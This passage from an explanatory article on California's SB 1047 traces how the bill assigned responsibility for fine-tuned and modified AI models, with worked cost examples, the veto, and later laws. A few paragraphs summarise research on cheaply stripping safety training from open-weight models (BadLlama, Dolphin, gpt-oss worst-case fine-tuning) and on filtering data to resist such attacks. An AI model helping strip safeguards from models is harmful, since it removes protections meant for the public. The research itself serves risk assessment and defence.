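So he proposed that a modified model would stop being a derivative once the new developer had used 25 percent of the original training compute on it, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. Acme, not Meta, would then have had all the duties for Acme-5.

The 25 percent limit would have solved the Acme problem, but it would still have left the original developer responsible for expensive modifications. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit comes to 2.5 × 10^25, more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. If the original run cost $100 million, the developer would have had to answer for changes costing up to about $25 million. Compute also doesn't measure the work of collecting data. A government laboratory might spend ten years collecting secret results and then fine-tune a model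 on them in an afternoon, and the original developer would still have supplied almost all the compute.

Charles Foster described a problem that no such limit would fix. Suppose developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines the two into something dangerous. Because the definition of a derivative included combinations with other software, the result could count as a derivative of A's model, even though A was, in Foster's words, "clearly not at fault".

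Mowshowitz addressed this with his other amendment, which would have compared the harm with a world where safe covered models were still available. If C could have used another safe model instead of A's, A's model made no real difference and B alone would be responsible. This works when A's model is easy to replace, but helps less when the danger comes from the combination itself and no other safe model could replace A's.

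When critics objected that people could cheaply make any capable open model unsafe, Mowshowitz asked why anyone should then be allowed to release one. If the bill stopped such releases, he told Understanding AI, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

### What experiments have found

In an example Howard gave, the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B called reports of detention camps for Uyghurs "a complete lie". Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and their version, Dolphin, described the camps and gave the estimated number of people in them. This is one example from a critic of the bill. It shows that so little training can change a model's answers, but not that it can add a difficult skill.

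Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Under the February text, training a model to refuse harmful requests would therefore have been a poor safeguard on its own for an open release. The developer would have had to rely mainly on limiting what the model could do without that training.

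OpenAI tested those limits before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have slightly extended what open-weight models could already do in biology.

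This is close to the test that the February text required, and it shows that a developer with enough money and expertise can run such a test before release. The comparison with o3 would have supported a positive safety determination if o3 itself was safe enough. The comparison with other open models might not have counted, because the February baseline excluded every covered model, and some of those open models may have been powerful enough to be covered.

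A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text. That was more than ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. These results are good evidence against Howard's 2024 claim that developers could install safeguards in a system but not in a model.

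But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The February text counted access to tools and data as a post-training modification, so a developer would have had to allow for that too. The developer would also have had to consider an attacker who trained the model on far more than 300 million tokens, because the bill set no limit on how much retraining the original developer was responsible for.

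## How did "critical harm" replace the definition, and who answered for modified models in the end?

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, when "hazardous capability" was still the bill's central term. A derivative model also still counted as a derivative however much someone changed it. The Assembly then amended the bill five times, according to the California Legislature's record of actions.

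In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million and publishes the weights. A software firm fine-tunes one copy with 4 × 10^25 operations, and a hobbyist fine-tunes another with 10^22. At the company's price per operation, the firm spends about $30 million and the hobbyist about $7,500. Under the February text, both fine-tuned models were derivative models. Unless the company could rule out a hazardous capability, it had to take precautions against the misuse of either one, while the firm and the hobbyist had almost no obligations.

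### Wiener's amendments of 5 June

Wiener proposed the first round of amendments himself, before any Assembly hearing. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dropped the benchmark test and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. This addressed Ball's worry about startups whose cheap models matched expensive ones. It also meant that the bill would cover fewer models as computing got cheaper. At the price in the example, 10^26 operations cost only $75 million, so the actual threshold at that price was about 1.33 × 10^26 operations.

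The comparison clause now counted a harm if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". The criminals in the comparison could therefore still use any exempt model, which is close to what Mowshowitz had proposed. Help with a gang's office work no longer made a model hazardous, provided that a comparably useful exempt model existed. The first developer to reach a new level of capability would not have had one to point to. The wording was also circular, because a model qualified for the exemption if it lacked hazardous capabilities, and whether it lacked them depended on which models qualified.

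A developer seeking the exemption now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The amendment added that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, presumably to answer critics who kept calling the standard a guarantee. Wiener also addressed two smaller complaints by adjusting the $500 million figure for inflation from 2026 and correcting "was used" to "is used" in the rule on derivatives.

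For modified models, Wiener adopted the 25 percent limit that Mowshowitz had suggested, but not the alternative cap of 10^26 operations. A model fine-tuned with more than a quarter of the original compute no longer counted as a derivative, so Acme would have been responsible for Acme-5. In the $150 million example, the limit comes to 5 × 10^25 operations. The firm's model, at 20 percent, was therefore still a derivative and the original developer's responsibility, as was the hobbyist's. A developer that let others fine-tune its model also had to give them enough information to tell whether they had crossed the limit, which in practice meant revealing how much compute it had used.

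If the firm had used 6 × 10^25 operations, just above the limit, its model would not have been a derivative of the company's. It would itself have been a covered model only if the company's original training counted toward the total, and the wording left that open. If that training didn't count, nobody would have had any duties for the firm's model.

The definition of full shutdown now referred to computers controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator, instead of "a person". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a further exception, for models that people accessed under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". This seems to be a roundabout description of an ordinary open license, which anyone can accept without asking. CalChamber complained, reasonably, that the exception was needlessly hard to interpret.

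### The committee's rewrite

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June and approved it 8–0, with amendments that the Legislature printed on 20 June. The amendments deleted "hazardous capability", the modification clause and the limited duty exemption. The committee gave its reasons in an analysis for the hearing (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

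One reason for the change was that the definitions were circular. "Critical harm" was defined only by reference to the list under "hazardous capability", and a hazardous capability was in effect the capability to enable a harm on that list. This was clumsy more than confusing, since the list was readable enough. The committee moved the list into the definition of critical harm and rewrote the duties around the risk of "causing or enabling" such a harm.

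The committee also thought the comparison clause excused too much. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which might not count because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. A stabbing spree would hardly have met the bill's thresholds anyway, but the same reasoning could have excused a much larger crime that an AI carried out by itself, if a big enough criminal organization could have committed it without AI.

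According to the committee, Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The new text therefore excluded harms from information in a model's output "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called its own solution imperfect. The text did not account for information that had reached the internet from another advanced AI. It also gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post.

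Removing the comparison clause brought back the problem of general usefulness. The new exclusion covered only information, but a model that does a gang's translation and bookkeeping supplies labor. On a broad reading of "enabling", that labor counted as enabling critical harm. In this respect the June rewrite covered more than the text it replaced.

The committee quoted CalChamber's catch-22 argument against the exemption with apparent approval, although seeking an exemption had been optional since April. It added that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The provision CalChamber had attacked was gone, but every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety protocol, assess the model before release and certify its compliance every year.

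Deleting the modification clause removed the reference to third-party experts, but a developer's protocol still had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

The new list of critical harms included cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties, not only those that caused $500 million in damage. The autonomous conduct now had to amount to a "serious or violent felony". California's fixed lists of these felonies don't include ordinary fraud, so an AI that swindled people out of a billion dollars would probably not have counted unless the catch-all for comparable harms applied. Weapons still had to cause mass casualties, so the Future of Life Institute's point about a contaminated city center still applied.

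### A fixed limit for fine-tuning

The committee also found a loophole in "derivative model". The old definition included unmodified copies and did not require anyone else to own them. A developer could train a model, copy it to other machines and claim that the copy, as a derivative, was free of most duties. A court would probably have seen through this, but the committee closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and "covered model derivatives". The new term included:

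- unmodified copies of a covered model
- copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning
- copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- copies combined with other software.

Fine-tuning a covered model with more than that created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. The firm, which used 4 × 10^25 operations, had all the developer's duties for its version. The company remained responsible for the hobbyist's version. The definition of a covered model now expressly mentioned fine-tuned models, which also closed the gap in the 5 June text.

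A fixed limit is easier to apply than a percentage, because nobody needs to know how much compute the original model took. But the more compute the original took, the smaller the limit was as a share of it. The limit was 30 percent for a model just at the threshold, 15 percent for the company's model, and 3 percent for a model of 10^27 operations.

The bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that amounted to nearly a third of the original training, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against changes on that scale. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior at 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to roughly 200,000 tokens. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, as leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggest, that is about one part in 65 million of the original training.

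The mismatch is striking, but a change in behavior can be trivial, such as a new tone or format, and teaching a model a difficult new skill generally takes more training. If the limit had been as low as 200,000 tokens, a hobbyist could have become legally responsible for a dangerous model in an afternoon, and the company that spent $150 million on it would no longer have been responsible. The committee left the question to the Frontier Model Division, which could change both compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but not the $100 million threshold.

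### What July and August changed

The main threshold was still 10^26 operations and $100 million in July, as the law firm Orrick (2024) reported on the 19th. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, which was hostile to the bill, mistakenly credited the July version with introducing the $100 million threshold, which dated from 5 June, and found little else new. Its larger complaint was that big open models would still be hard to develop or use in California, because their developers had to prevent dangerous downstream modifications.

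The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 on August 15 with further amendments, which Nathan Calvin explained on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Many of them followed suggestions from Anthropic, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

"Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The old standard required the safety protocol to give grounds for confidence that the model was safe. The new one judged the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a developer could miss a danger that no reasonable developer would have spotted and still comply. A critic quoted by SC Media asked who would evaluate this, and whether it would be a government board. A court would, as in any negligence case, and the final text listed four things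 for it to consider: the quality of the safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

The version that the California Legislature sent to the governor narrowed the definition of critical harm in most respects. A model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. For a cyberattack, it had to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, which excluded the phishing email and most of the gang's office work. But the exclusion for public information now applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a workable plan for a bioweapon, which would still count even though each paper is public.

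Autonomous crime was the exception. The final text no longer required a serious or violent felony, only a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, so a billion-dollar fraud was covered again.

There were two further exclusions. One excluded harms caused by a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. This is a fair answer to Charles Foster's case, where someone combines developer A's safe model with developer B's unsafe one. If A's model did not materially contribute, the exclusion protected A. If the danger came from the combination, A might still have had to show reasonable care.

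The other exclusion covered harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing a model. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The exclusion protects developers much less than it seems to, because a hobbyist with $7,500 cannot build a $150 million model from scratch. The developer's release would therefore nearly always have materially enabled what the hobbyist did with the model.

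### Who answered for the cheap version?

The August amendments added a cost threshold for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model now became the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The state could adjust the compute threshold, but the cost threshold could change only with inflation. The firm in the example spent $30 million, so it was still responsible for its own version.

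| Version | When fine-tuning made a new model | Who answered for the firm's version (4 × 10^25) | Who answered for the hobbyist's version (10^22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Never | The company | The company |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute, here 5 × 10^25 | The company | The company |
| 20 June | From 3 × 10^25 operations | The firm | The company |
| August, final | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | The firm | The company |

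Supporters presented the $10 million threshold as a protection for open source, and it did protect people who fine-tune models. If anything, it left those who publish models more exposed, because Consumer Watchdog was right that the original developer would be responsible for versions fine-tuned for less than that amount.

The new line was poorly drafted. The final text defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If those words refer to the cost of the fine-tuning, the hobbyist's $7,500 version is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The company would then have answered for a $12 million modification but not for a cheap one, which makes no sense. The words can also describe the limit itself, meaning that 3 × 10^25 operations cost over $10 million, and a court would probably have preferred that reading.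 *Guide to SB 1047*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, also treats fine-tunes below the compute limit as derivatives. The literal reading would not have helped the company much anyway, because it still could not release its own model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would materially enable a critical harm, and its tests had to allow for later modifications.

Calvin mentions one more change, for models that several parties fine-tune in turn. A party became a developer only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself. Three firms that each added 2 × 10^25 operations to the same model would all have stayed below the threshold, although the model had received 6 × 10^25 in total. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from deliberately splitting up a run. If firms split the work without meaning to avoid the threshold, it is unclear from the text who was responsible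 for the resulting model.

The final version also settled the argument about full shutdown. The June rewrite had limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to those "controlled by a developer", but had not done the same for the covered model itself, an omission Andreessen Horowitz criticized. The enrolled text applied the limit to both.

### The late opposition, the votes and the veto

By August the bill's opponents included members of Congress. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse, and that the shutdown duty would deter them from publishing models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support the bill's requirements. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from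 Anthropic* reports that eight of the 52 California members of the House signed a letter saying the bill would "create unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Li wrote before the amendments of 15 August, which resolved the point about shutdown but not the one about misuse. The company still had to take reasonable care over what the hobbyist might do.

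Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied to Li in the same magazine that the act would "protect the public". Elon Musk also supported it. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom that the company was fighting requirements it mostly claimed to follow already, which OpenAI called a mischaracterization. The former employees' argument works well for safety protocols and testing, but it is less relevant to modified models, because a company that keeps its weights private has far fewer versions modified by outsiders to worry about.

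The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported the vote as 41 to 9 that evening, probably before the last members had added their votes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day, with eight more senators voting against the bill than in May.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He did not mention derivative models, fine-tuning or open source in his veto message. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summed up the veto as a concern about which models the bill covered. Newsom objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. However, the bill did reach one kind of small model, because the original developer's duties extended to cheap, specialized versions of a covered model.

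### Later rules

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traces Wiener's next bill, SB 53, to these events. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which gives casualties the numerical threshold that SB 1047 lacked. It keeps the exclusions for public information and for models that did not materially contribute to a harm. It has no category for derivatives, and it counts only those who have used or plan to use more than 10^26 operations as frontier developers, which excludes both the firm and the hobbyist. The company has no general duty of care for their versions either, because SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish safety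 frameworks and follow them. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. That version held a developer responsible for what another person did with a model only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

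The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 went back to a percentage for modified models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations for the company's model, so the firm, which became a developer under California's final text, would not count as a provider in Europe.
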